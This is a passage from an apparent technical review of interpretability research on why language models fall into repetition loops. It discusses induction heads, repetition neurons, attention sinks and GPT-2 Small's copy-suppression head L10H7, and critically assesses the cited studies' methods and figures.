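The proof gets this bound by using log|V| as the entropy before the step, which assumes that every token is equally likely to come next. With 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary, log|V| is 11.9 nats. With k = 1 and D = 0.65, the bound then requires entropy to fall by 7.7 in the first step, which is more than the entire initial entropy of 4.8 that Wang and colleagues report for the toxic condition.

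With a smaller k, entropy would still eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. With k = 0.01, this would happen after 62 steps, and the experiment ran for 512. A fixed minimum fall per step also does not imply the exponential decay that the paper says it produces.

The measurements are more informative than the lemma. Entropy fell at a rate of 1.7 (the paper doesn't give units) when D was at least 0.65, compared with 0.3 when D was below 0.5. This is consistent with self-reinforcement, but both entropy and the heads' influence change as copies accumulate, so the correlation can't establish that one drives the other, and an intervention provides better evidence.

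### Turning the heads down

At generation step t, Wang and colleagues divide the output of each induction head by log(t + 2) and leave the other heads unchanged. The divisor is about 2.5 at the tenth token, 4.6 at the hundredth and 6.2 at the 512th. It depends only on how much the model has written, so it weakens copying as much in a long, varied answer as in a loop. At the end of a long letter, for example, the induction heads would contribute less to reproducing a client's name correctly.

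The paper's results for this fix are hard to reconcile. According to the text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accurately followed requested counts up to 512. But a table comparing ways to scale the heads lists 118.9 for the logarithmic method on the 512-repetition test and 186.7 for dividing by t. Halving the heads' output throughout left the model repeating past the maximum length. If these figures are numbers of copies, the recommended logarithmic method produced less than a quarter of the requested copies, and dividing by t came closer.

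The table may report averages over all nine requested counts, which are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The average requested count is 113.6, so 118.9 would be close to correct and the logarithmic method would be the best of the three. However, according to the caption, the figures are for the 512-repetition test alone.

Wang and colleagues also tested other constants in place of 2. They report that 1 was too weak to control repetition and that 10 was strong enough to harm in-context learning, though they give no scores for that harm. But by the hundredth token, 1 and 10 give nearly the same divisor (4.62 and 4.70), so any difference in their effects must come from the first few dozen tokens.

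The fix reportedly raised perplexity on stories, technical writing and dialogue only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. But perplexity is a poor measure of harm here, since looping text has very low perplexity, and an average over ordinary prose could hide much worse predictions on the few tokens that the model needs to copy. Wang and colleagues list weaker in-context learning as a possible trade-off.

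Even with these problems, the intervention is some evidence that the heads matter, because weakening them over time changed how long the model kept repeating. Holding the heads at half their normal output did not stop the repetition, so that much output, together with the rest of the network, was enough to sustain it.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

Some MLP neurons, like some attention heads, change when text starts to repeat. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for these neurons in four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model called LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They collected 1,000 repetitive passages from each model, sampling the first ten tokens at random so that the passages would differ. They counted a passage as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

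Repetition neurons are the neurons whose average activation increases most between the 30 tokens before a repetition begins and the next 30. The repetition begins where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. Only a few of Gemma-2B's 294,912 neurons showed a large increase, and the activation of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued.

In all four models, the last layer had the most of these neurons, and the middle layers had a second, smaller concentration. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle detect the repeated pattern and the ones at the end make the model copy it.

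The second half of this suggestion needs qualification. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The next word differs from loop to loop, so a few neurons that fire in every loop can't determine which word it is. A neuron in the middle layers could still promote copying in general by changing what later attention heads do. A neuron in the last layer has no attention heads after it, but it could sharpen the model's existing prediction or lower the logits of tokens that would end the passage.

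To check whether the neurons contribute to loops, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new repetitive passages from each model and set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where the repetition began. This cut the number of repetitive passages by up to 25%, or up to 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off randomly chosen neurons. Perplexity changed little. (Disabling such neurons can also impair a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples.)

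The conclusion that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem treats the causes of a loop as shares that add up to 100%, which they need not do. If heads and neurons could each sustain a loop alone, removing either would have little effect, and both would seem unimportant. Removing either would stop a loop that needed both, so each would seem responsible for the whole problem. The experiment measures how often loops stop when these neurons are silenced, starting from a context that already contains a complete copy of the repeated text.

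Hiraoka and Inui also tried the reverse, taking 100 passages that did not repeat and adding 1.0 to the activations of the repetition neurons from the 51st token on. The more neurons they boosted, the more passages became repetitive. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sinks. It finished its sentence and then repeated one from before the intervention, "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean." This is what we would expect if the neurons encourage copying and other components supply the words.

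Activating randomly chosen neurons also made many passages repetitive, though fewer. Hiraoka and Inui take this to mean that unstable internal states also contribute to repetition. The result also makes other experiments harder to interpret, because an intervention can cause loops just by disrupting the network.

### Do the neurons work with induction heads?

If repetition neurons respond to the output of induction heads, the two might appear in nearby layers. Hiraoka and Inui tested this with the same repetitive passages, sorting attention heads by which tokens they attended to. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", the next token should be "c". An induction head attends to earlier occurrences of "c", the token to be copied. A second type, which they call a self-finding head, attends to earlier occurrences of "e", the current token. They assigned a head to one of these types if more than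 half of its attention went to the relevant tokens.

In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons were concentrated in two groups of layers. Induction heads were also concentrated in both groups, and self-finding heads in one. The match wasn't exact, since induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, repetition neurons were not clearly concentrated in the same layers as induction heads, though some of their peaks in early layers matched peaks of self-finding heads.

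Comparing layers is a weak test of whether the heads and neurons are connected. A neuron reads the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier layer, so an induction head in layer 14 could drive a neuron in layer 18. Two components in the same layer might also be unrelated. Ablating the heads and recording whether the neurons still respond to repetition would test this more directly.

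Self-finding heads may be part of a copying circuit. GPT-2 appears to use a second version of induction, in which the earlier of the two heads has the attention pattern that Hiraoka and Inui describe for self-finding heads. Wang and colleagues loosely describe induction heads as attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, but by Hiraoka and Inui's definitions, a head that does this is a self-finding head. The patching score doesn't depend on this description, but studies that use the term "induction head" aren't necessarily counting the same heads.

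Researchers can also look for repetition signals across groups of neurons. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yao and others that links excessive repetition to features found with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a layer's activity into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction can combine many neurons, so this method could in principle find a repetition signal too spread out to show up in any one of them.

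### The same words from different heads

Hiraoka and Inui collected loops that models fell into on their own, and Wang and colleagues studied loops they had asked models to produce. Both groups treat repetition as one phenomenon. Mahaut and Franzon tested this assumption by getting Pythia models to produce the same loop in two ways.

They started with the 82% of prompts that had led the 1.4-billion-parameter model into repetition, and kept as "natural loops" the cases where a cycle of more than one token occurred at least twice. For each natural loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated stretch, written out twice. The model continued the repetition in every case. It produces the same words in both conditions, so any difference inside the network must come from the text that preceded them.

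One such difference was that the model was more confident in the early cycles of natural loops, and another was which heads were involved. The table gives the contrast scores of four heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The contrast is positive if a head favors the token that continues the cycle and negative if it favors the likeliest token that would break it. "L4H4" means head 4 in layer 4.

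| Head | Natural loop | Prompted copying |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades | Stays strong, reaching 0.15 |
| L9H9 | Jumps at the second cycle, still near 0.15 by the eighth | Declines after the second cycle, below 0 by the eighth |
| L8H12 | Settles around 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never above 0.05 | Around 0.15 |

L4H4 and L9H9 take part in both kinds of loop, but in natural loops they reach full strength only at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that these heads respond to repeated text whatever its source. A prompted copy contains repeated text from the start, but in a natural loop the model has to generate some first. If so, something else starts a natural loop, and the copying heads contribute once there is enough text to copy.

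L8H12 and L10H2 are each specific to one condition. L8H12 pushes the model toward continuing the cycle in a natural loop but toward breaking it in a prompted copy, even though the tokens in the cycle are the same.

In prompted copying, most of the remaining heads have a contrast just above zero, so they make little difference. A few oppose the cycle, with contrasts as low as −0.18, and they become more numerous and stronger with each cycle. In natural loops, nearly every head favors the cycle a little and none opposes it significantly. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that prompted copying depends on a small number of specialised heads, while natural loops result from weak contributions across the network.

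The opposing heads didn't prevent repetition. Every copying prompt led to a loop, and the repetition continued even in the later cycles, where opposition was strongest. Mahaut and Franzon are unsure what these heads do and mention that they may be suppressing competing continuations. It is more natural to read them as opposing the loop too weakly to stop it, because a head with negative contrast gives relative support to a competing token.

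### How far to trust the comparison

Mahaut and Franzon may have found no opposing heads in natural loops partly because they kept only prompts that had led to repetition. If some heads do oppose natural loops and sometimes succeed, those successes would be among the 18% of prompts they discarded. Measuring the same heads on those prompts, at points where the model could have repeated a sentence but didn't, would help to settle this.

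Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because the opposing heads did appear in the copying prompts, which used the same sequences. Something about the surrounding text affects whether these heads oppose the cycle. In a natural loop, the preceding text makes the repeated sentence likely even apart from copying, whereas in a copying prompt the two earlier copies are the only reason to expect a third.

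The linear map that Mahaut and Franzon fitted for each head can learn to predict the model's final output from any correlated activity in the head, including information that the rest of the network never uses. When the model is very confident, as it is in natural loops, this could make many heads appear to slightly support the cycle. It doesn't explain the strongest heads as easily, or the ones that reverse direction between conditions. Mahaut and Franzon didn't ablate any heads, so it isn't known whether a natural loop would continue without L8H12.

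The pattern also varies with model size. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, fell into repetition on 98.9% of prompts, usually with very short cycles, and relied on the same two heads in both conditions. At 6.9 billion parameters, several heads again opposed prompted copying and there were signs of the same broad support for natural loops, but Mahaut and Franzon had to run this model at reduced precision and consider the results less reliable. The share of prompts leading to repetition barely changed between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters (82.5% and 83.1%), although they say that larger models repeat less.

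### Repetition as a fallback

If copying heads only join a natural loop after it has begun, something else has to produce the first repeat. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi and others propose that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what to write. In Mahaut and Franzon's summary, a model asked for facts it doesn't have may start repeating itself. Smaller and less trained models do this more, while larger ones are more likely to make something up.

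This need not conflict with the high confidence that Mahaut and Franzon measured in natural loops, because a model can be uncertain about the facts and still be confident about the next token. For example, it might have listed three properties of a ruthenium catalyst and not know a fourth. At the start of the next sentence, many continuations might be about equally likely, with a repeat of the last sentence slightly ahead. Greedy decoding picks the repeat. From the second word on, the model can follow the earlier sentence, and its confidence is high. Mahaut and Franzon averaged confidence over whole cycles, which would hide one uncertain token among 25. They think both uncertainty and overconfidence can lead to repetition.

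The fallback account helps explain when loops start, but it doesn't identify the components responsible. It is equally compatible with a separate response to uncertainty and with copying heads that are always active but determine the output only when the rest of the network has no strong prediction. A useful test would compare the heads that push the model towards repetition at the token where it first turns back to an earlier sentence with those that keep the loop going ten cycles later.

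### When removing induction heads increases repetition

In an independent project on GPT-2 small, ablating the six top-ranked induction heads made text more repetitive, the opposite of what would be expected if induction heads sustain loops. The project measured how often tokens recurred within short windows of text. This measure rose by 0.31 when those six heads were ablated, but fell by only 0.02 when randomly chosen heads of other kinds were ablated. The increase peaked at around four ablated induction heads. GPT-2 medium showed a similar but weaker effect.

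The project also restored the original activations in the ablated model, which recovered nearly all of the difference. This rules out few alternative explanations, because restoring them should undo the ablation's effect whatever the reason for that effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from the repetition measure, which scores text as more repetitive if it uses "the" and "is" several times in 20 tokens, whether or not it enters a cycle. Given "The capital of India is", the intact model predicted "home" and the ablated one predicted "India". The second prediction repeats a token, but it is neither a loop nor an example of induction, since "India" had not followed an earlier "is".

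Induction heads may also help a model avoid repetition in ordinary text. They carry specific information about what should come next, such as the second half of a name. Without that information, the model might predict frequent words instead, or rely on other heads that copy any prominent word from the context. Later heads may also partly compensate for the ablated ones, an effect known as self-repair. Ablating random heads did not have the same effect, so disruption from ablation is a less convincing explanation on its own. It could still contribute if the network depends more on its induction heads than on other heads.

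The finding is therefore compatible with induction heads helping to sustain loops, but it suggests that removing them is not a simple cure. The heads could keep the text specific and varied before a loop begins, and the same operation would help reproduce a cycle once it is in the context. An experiment could separate these effects by ablating the heads only after a fixed number of cycles and counting how many outputs then leave the loop.

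Another approach is to train models so that their heads don't become strong copiers. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models trained without the usual incentive for inductive copying. When completing the second copy of a repeated sequence of random tokens, one such model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model, and a second version was 89% less accurate. The models also copied repeated Wikipedia passages less. Counting how often they loop when generating text freely would be a good test of whether loops need induction, because these networks would have developed without relying on it, whereas ablation removes heads that the rest of a network has learned to use.

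### Long runs of a single word

Mahaut and Franzon kept only cycles of more than one token, which avoided a further complication with one-word loops. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines a failure that looks like the reverse of a loop. Models asked to repeat a single word often stop and write unrelated text.

Yona and colleagues trace this to attention sinks. In many language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than its content justifies, and models need this to write fluently. The first attention layer marks the first token, and neurons in a later layer then amplify the residual stream at that position, which draws attention to it. When a text contains a long run of identical tokens, the first layer can't distinguish them from the first token and marks them too. These tokens then attract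 abnormally high attention, and the output diverges from what is expected.

A simplified calculation explains the confusion. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights that add up to one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its average is its own vector. If the text is one word repeated, and the vectors carry no information about position, every later position averages identical vectors and gets the same result. If 50 other tokens precede the run and the head attends equally to everything, the repeated word makes up 17% of the average after 10 copies and 91% after 500. The later a token comes in the run, the closer the head's output is to what it would be if that token were the first in the text.

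This makes the 512-repetition test that Wang and colleagues used harder to interpret, because the copying heads and the sink mechanism could both affect where attention goes in a run of several hundred identical tokens. Wang and colleagues found models that couldn't stop repeating a word, whereas Yona and colleagues found some that failed to keep going. The outcome may depend on the model, the word and the length of the run. Wang and colleagues also saw early stops with rare tokens, which could be related to the failure to keep repeating, but they didn't look for attention sinks.

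A loop made of a whole sentence should cause less of this confusion. However many times the sentence repeats, the average at each position still mixes the vectors of many different words, so it doesn't come to resemble the vector of a lone first token.

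## How does a copy-suppression head work?

Mahaut and Franzon found heads that favor breaking a cycle, but did not establish how they do it. The most detailed account of such a head concerns GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with roughly 100 million parameters. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue that one of its attention heads has the same main function in all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head lowers that token's logit.

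GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, numbered from zero. L10H7, a copy-suppression head, is head 7 in layer 10, so only one layer comes after it. By the time the head acts, the residual stream already contains a fairly definite prediction of the next token.

### From "love" to "war"

McDougall and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and".

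1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", which is already in the sentence.
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 forms a query that matches the key at "love", and it attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit writes a vector that points away from the direction for "love" in the unembedding, so the logit of "love" falls.

The correct word, "war", becomes more likely even if the head doesn't change its logit. As an invented example, suppose that without the head, "love" would have a probability of 40%, "war" 30%, and everything else 30%. If the head subtracts 1 from the logit of "love" and changes nothing else, "love" drops to 20% and "war" rises to 40%. GPT-2 Small completes the phrase as "love and love" when L10H7 is ablated.

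Unlike an induction head, whose query comes from the current token, L10H7 has a query that comes from the predicted next token, and it attends to an earlier occurrence of that token. McDougall and colleagues call the first step "prior copying", but the other two steps would work just as well if the earlier layers had predicted "love" for a reason other than its presence in the sentence.

The head does the same in ordinary web text. One passage describes how "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe". L10H7 attends to the first "Adobe" and lowers the probability of a second, which makes "passwords" more likely. In another passage, someone "successfully stopped cocaine and" alcohol, and the head lowers the probability of a second "cocaine".

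### How often the head does this

A few well-chosen sentences can make almost any head look as if it has a clear purpose. McDougall and colleagues therefore ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of its training data, and replaced the head's output with its average to find where this made the predictions worse. The 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of all the good it did. They sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

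- just before L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the context among the model's ten likeliest predictions;
- that token was one of the two that the head attended to most;
- it was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases passed. The last condition is hard to meet by chance, because a token chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would almost never be among the ten. But the sample contains only cases where the head helped. Across all of OpenWebText, the head worsened the prediction of the actual next token almost as often as it improved it. Writers often do repeat a word, and suppressing the repeat is then a mistake.

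The head's average benefit is small. In the published version of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Copy Suppression* (2024), removing the head's direct contribution to the logits raises the model's average loss by 0.0102 nats, from a little over 3. (A footnote puts this increase above 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with 0.0102.) Removing the head's effects through later components raises the loss by only 0.0016 nats. Because the direct contribution matters more, the rest of the analysis focuses on it.

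### What the head writes

The OV circuit can be studied without running the model on any text. Imagine that L10H7 attends to a single position, and that the position contains information about one token and nothing else. Multiplying three matrices then gives the head's effect on every logit:

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E).

Here W_E is the embedding, the matrix that turns each token into a vector. MLP0 is the MLP in the first layer, W_OV is the head's OV circuit, and W_U is the unembedding. McDougall and colleagues pass the embedding through MLP0 because later layers of GPT-2 Small appear to identify tokens mainly by MLP0's output. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream right after MLP0 lowered the model's loss from 3.047 to 3.044.

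The result is a square table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "love" lists what the head would add to each logit if it attended to "love". Its diagonal entry is the effect on "love" itself, which should be strongly negative if the head suppresses the tokens it attends to. The diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%.

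In real text, positions also contain information about surrounding words, so McDougall and colleagues checked the result on OpenWebText. They took every pair of positions where the head gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier position. In 78.24% of these pairs, the token at the earlier position was among the ten that the head suppressed most, which is close to the figure from the weights.

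Most of the clearest exceptions are function words such as "of", "the", "in", "to" and "their". The head can attend to them without pushing their logits down much. A recent "the" is little help in predicting whether the word will appear again soon, so there may be less overconfident copying of such words for the head to correct.

The head also suppresses variants of the word it attends to. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was related to the attended one. In a text that mentioned "America's private prisons" and later "the biggest private", for example, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison" as the next token. McDougall and colleagues suggest calling this semantic copy suppression. They say that similarity between the tokens' vectors accounts for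 some of the effect but probably not all of it.

The term "semantic" is broader than the test for related tokens, which covers only differences in form: capitalization, a preceding space, plurals, words with the same root, and different ways of splitting a word into tokens. The test doesn't cover synonyms, so the result isn't evidence that L10H7 suppresses paraphrases.

### Where the head attends

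A similar calculation describes the QK circuit:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E).

This time the query is a token's unembedding vector, as though the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token. The key is again a token's embedding after MLP0. The row for "love" lists how strongly the head would attend to each possible token in the context when the model is predicting "love". For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, so the head attends most to the token the model is predicting.

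A simpler kind of head, which must be ruled out, might produce the same large diagonal entries by attending to earlier copies of the current token, regardless of the model's predictions. At "All's fair in love and", such a head would attend to any earlier "and". The entries could look the same because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix both to encode the tokens it reads and to turn its final vector into predictions, so the vector for predicting "love" could resemble the vector for having just read "love".

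To test whether L10H7 only matches identical tokens, McDougall and colleagues replaced the unembedding on the query side with the embedding after MLP0, so that both sides represented tokens the model had read. A head that only matched identical tokens should still rank the matching token first. For L10H7, the median rank of the matching token fell from first to between 64th and 79th, depending on the version of the embedding.

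L3H0, which earlier work identified as a duplicate-token head, looks for copies of the current token and shows the reverse pattern. Its median rank for the matching token was second when the query represented a token just read, and about 1,900th when the query represented a prediction. The comparison shows that L10H7 responds mainly to predictions. L10H7 may still match the current token to some extent, since its rank of 79th out of 50,000 is far above chance.

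### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The two matrices describe idealized inputs. To find out how much of the head's behavior on real text these matrices explain, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, then measured how much the model's predictions changed.

The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to, and the ablation restricts this sum in two ways.

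On the OV side, it keeps only each vector's component along the unembedding direction of the token at that position, and only if that component is negative. The vector from "love" can therefore lower the logit of "love", but it can't raise it or carry any other information.

The QK part of the ablation ranks the tokens in the context by how strongly the logit lens predicts each as the next token. It keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the rest with their averages. At the end of "All's fair in love and", for example, it keeps the vector from "love", because earlier layers strongly predict that word, and replaces the vector from "in".

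The measure of success uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If π is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and π' is its distribution under an ablation, the divergence is

D(π‖π') = Σ_i π_i log(π_i / π'_i).

McDougall and colleagues averaged this over OpenWebText for the restricted head, giving D_CSPA, and for a head whose whole direct effect they had replaced with its average, giving D_MA. (CSPA stands for "copy suppression-preserving ablation" and MA for "mean ablation".) The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

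1 − D_CSPA / D_MA.

It is 100% if the restricted head leaves every prediction unchanged, and zero if restricting the head does as much damage as removing it.

| Restriction on the head | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV and QK together | 76.9% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| OV and QK together, on the 1% of completions where removing the head changes predictions most | 88.1% |

The OV restriction loses 18.9 percentage points and the QK restriction only 4.8, so most of what the ablation misses is in what the head writes. Some of this may be suppression of related words, since the restricted head can push only along the direction of the exact token it attends to.

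McDougall and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that copy suppression is at least 76.9% of the head's role. A high score allows larger errors than that wording suggests, because for small changes the divergence grows with roughly the square of the error. In the invented example above, the full head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, and a restricted head that lowered it by only 0.5 would still score 77%. A score of 76.9% can therefore mean that the restricted head's effect on the logits is off by about half.

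McDougall and colleagues also applied these restrictions to other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. The restrictions seem to preserve much of what late heads do in general, so L10H7's advantage over those heads is more informative than its score of 76.9% alone.

Copy suppression explains 82% of the effect if the comparison instead uses the average change in the loss, where improvements and errors can cancel out. The figure falls to 45% if the comparison uses the average size of the change at each token, regardless of direction. McDougall and colleagues attribute some of this gap to cases where the head changes the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, which affects the loss but hardly affects the divergence. The squaring effect probably contributes too. In the example, the half-strength head that scores 77% on divergence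 recovers only 59% of the change in loss when the next word is "war".

These results support the claim that the head mainly suppresses copying, particularly where the head matters most, but they don't show that the remaining 23.1% precisely measures everything else it does.

### Three ways to describe a head that opposes copying

Papers use the terms "negative head", "copy suppression" and "anti-induction head", which can all apply to the same head. The example of "Mrs Dursley" shows how they differ. When the name has appeared once and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the logit of "Dursley". A head in a later layer might then lower it.

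A "negative head" is a head whose main effect, across many texts, is to lower the model's confidence in particular tokens. Using the term doesn't require knowing why the head lowers confidence in a token such as "Dursley", but a single example isn't enough to justify it.

The term "anti-induction head" describes a head's behavior on repeated sequences. Such a head lowers the probability of the token that followed the current one last time, whereas an induction head would raise it. Researchers usually test for this with a sequence of random tokens shown twice, so that only the repetition makes any token likely.

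"Copy suppression" refers to a mechanism in which a head lowers the logit for "Dursley" because earlier layers have predicted that token and it is already in the context. A head could also lower the logit without relying on that prediction, by finding the earlier "Mrs", attending to the token after it, and reducing that token's logit, like an induction head with its output reversed. Olsson and colleagues' original name for anti-induction heads, "anti-copying prefix search", fits this second mechanism better.

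Both mechanisms attend to the same position and lower the same logit, but ablating the induction heads could distinguish them. A copy-suppression head should then stop lowering the logit for "Dursley", unless something else still predicts that token. A head that does its own prefix matching should keep lowering the logit.

The evidence that L10H7 depends on earlier predictions comes from a different task. In 2023, Kevin Wang and others studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people. For example, a sentence might say that John and Mary went shopping together and end with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". A small group of "name mover" heads copy the correct answer, "John", from earlier in the sentence, while L10H7 and one other prominent head lower its logit. Copy suppression would explain why L10H7 does this, because "John" is both predicted and in the context. L10H7 doesn't lower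 the logit enough to change the model's top prediction.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing what the name movers passed on to L10H7, substituting their output from a prompt with different names. L10H7 then attended almost equally to the two names in the sentence, with a difference of only 0.08 on average. Its preference for "John" therefore depended on the name movers. (This dependence also complicates experiments that remove copying heads, because the suppression weakens along with them.)

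They then compared the two behaviors across heads in several model families. For each head, they measured how much it lowered the model's prediction of the correct name in sentences like the one above, and of the repeated token in sequences of random tokens. Among heads that lowered both, the two effects were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the largest effect on both tasks in GPT-2 Small. They conclude that one mechanism produces both behaviors.

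That interpretation is reasonable, especially for L10H7, whose weights also support it. For the other heads the evidence is only correlational, and it is weaker because the comparison singled out heads with both scores positive. In a wider comparison, McDougall and colleagues also found heads that suppressed copying in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences, and others that did the reverse. A head that passes the anti-induction test may therefore be performing copy suppression, but the test can't establish that it is.

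### What does the head respond to?

The query is the least complete part of the account. According to the weights, L10H7 should attend strongly to "love" when the residual stream contains the unembedding direction for "love". The QK restriction, which limits the head to strongly predicted tokens, loses little. This result is consistent with the weights but doesn't show that the predicted token's direction produces the attention, because the restriction only limits which positions the head may use and leaves its original attention to those positions in place.

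McDougall and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which they recalculated the head's attention to each token in the context using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. They did not change the OV side. This version explained 25% of the head's effect, compared with 95.2% for the filter.

The failures often involved proper nouns and words similar to them. McDougall and colleagues therefore let the calculation also use the directions of related tokens, and fitted two adjustments for each token in the vocabulary, one to scale its attention score and one to shift it. The figure rose to 61%, but it is harder to interpret than the first because fitted adjustments for about 50,000 tokens could make up for many kinds of missing information.

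They also looked at the 57 cases out of 6,000 where the improved version still changed the predictions substantially. In 39 of these, the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that the calculation missed instances of copy suppression, not that the head had an unrelated function.

The predicted token's direction has a causal effect on the head's attention. When McDougall and colleagues took the component of one name mover's output in the direction of the correct name and added it to L10H7's query at increasing strength, the head attended more and more to that name. The component at right angles to this direction also mattered, and contributed slightly more in one breakdown of the head's attention scores. It came mostly from the same name movers, so it may be another sign that the model has copied a word, but McDougall and colleagues say they don't know what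 it represents.

The approximation of the keys is also imperfect. Where the head was most useful, the two tokens it attended to most each received an average of 0.21 of its attention. That attention fell by a median of 0.09 when the keys contained only the tokens' embeddings after MLP0, and by 0.06 when they included what the model computes about a token without information from the surrounding text.

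McDougall and colleagues explain which token L10H7 will probably suppress if it acts, but not when it acts or how strongly. If GPT-2 Small entered a loop, we could expect the head to suppress the next repeated noun, but we couldn't calculate from the published mechanism whether it would lower that noun's logit by 0.5 or by 3.

### A later analysis with sparse autoencoders

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) later studied the same head in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, without starting from the hypothesis of copy suppression. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 Small. The directions an autoencoder learns are called features, and in layer 10 an average of 16 were active at once.

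Each autoencoder covers a whole layer, so a feature can draw on several heads. To estimate how much of a feature comes from each head, Kissane and colleagues cut its direction into 12 slices, one per head, and compared their lengths:

h_k = ‖d_k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_j‖,

where d_k is the slice that belongs to head k. A feature with a slice of length 3 for one head and slices of total length 3 for the other eleven would get half its weight from that head.

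An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct layer 10's output learned features that strongly lower the logit of a token in the context. Tracing each feature's activation back to the positions that produced it confirmed that earlier occurrences of the suppressed token were responsible. Head L10H7 contributed most to these features. The autoencoder had therefore learned to represent the behavior that McDougall and colleagues described.

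This confirmation is modest because Kissane and colleagues present these features briefly and don't measure how much of the head's output the features cover. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The autoencoders appear to miss part of the suppression. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of late layers with the autoencoders' reconstruction, GPT-2 Small favored the correct name more strongly in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They suspect this happened because the reconstruction left out the heads that oppose that name, but they did not investigate it. The model's other predictions also changed enough to suggest that the reconstructions did more general damage. The researchers think late layers may need a separate feature for each name, and such features would be active too rarely for the autoencoder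 to learn them well.

Kissane and colleagues also estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have at least two unrelated roles. They inspected only the ten features most closely tied to each head, so the estimate is rough. If it is about right, a head whose behavior mostly fits one description is unusual, and the success in describing L10H7 may not extend to other heads that oppose copying.

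They left most QK circuits unexplained, including L10H7's. But they decomposed part of the attention score of the name mover L9H9 into pairs of features, each with one feature on the query side and one on the key side. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variation in the scores across 100 prompts. Applying the same method to L10H7 could show what its query contains besides the direction of the predicted token.

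## Why does training produce heads that oppose copying, and how common are they?

Researchers first noticed heads that oppose copying while studying something else. In their 2022 work on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues found anti-induction heads in large models, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would copy. Kevin Wang and others, studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about two people, found heads that lower the logit of the correct name, which became known as negative name movers. In both settings the correct token is a copy of an earlier one, so these heads only make the predictions worse.

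The correlation that McDougall and colleagues found between the two effects suggests that both groups observed the same general behavior. This behavior slightly lowers the model's average loss on ordinary text, and training can favor a head that is often wrong as long as it improves the average. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small make the prediction worse on more than a quarter of tokens. It is less clear why training would produce strong copying in some heads and separate heads that partly undo it, instead of just weaker copying.

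### Three proposed reasons

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations, which they call speculative, and suggest a test for each.

The heads may prevent overconfidence. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so raising the probability of an already likely token can lower the loss only slightly but can increase it a lot. Suppose a token has a probability of 90% and the network adds 1 to its logit, which raises the probability to 96%. The loss falls by 0.07 nats if the token is correct and rises by 0.93 nats if it is wrong. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is correct more than about 93% of the time. McDougall and colleagues suggest looking at the texts where a negative head helps most as it is forming, to see whether the wrong token already had such a high probability.

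This explanation needs a reason why training doesn't just weaken the copying heads. Several heads may often copy the same token at once. Each could be useful alone even if their combined effect is too strong, and only a later head can respond to that combined effect.

The heads may instead correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to recur once they have appeared, so early heads could learn to copy prominent words before the model has learned when a repeat would be wrong. For example, GPT-2 Small produces the completion "love and love" without L10H7. But this example comes from a finished model, so it shows what the head does now, which may not be why it formed. The proposed test is whether negative heads form at the same time as other heads start copying.

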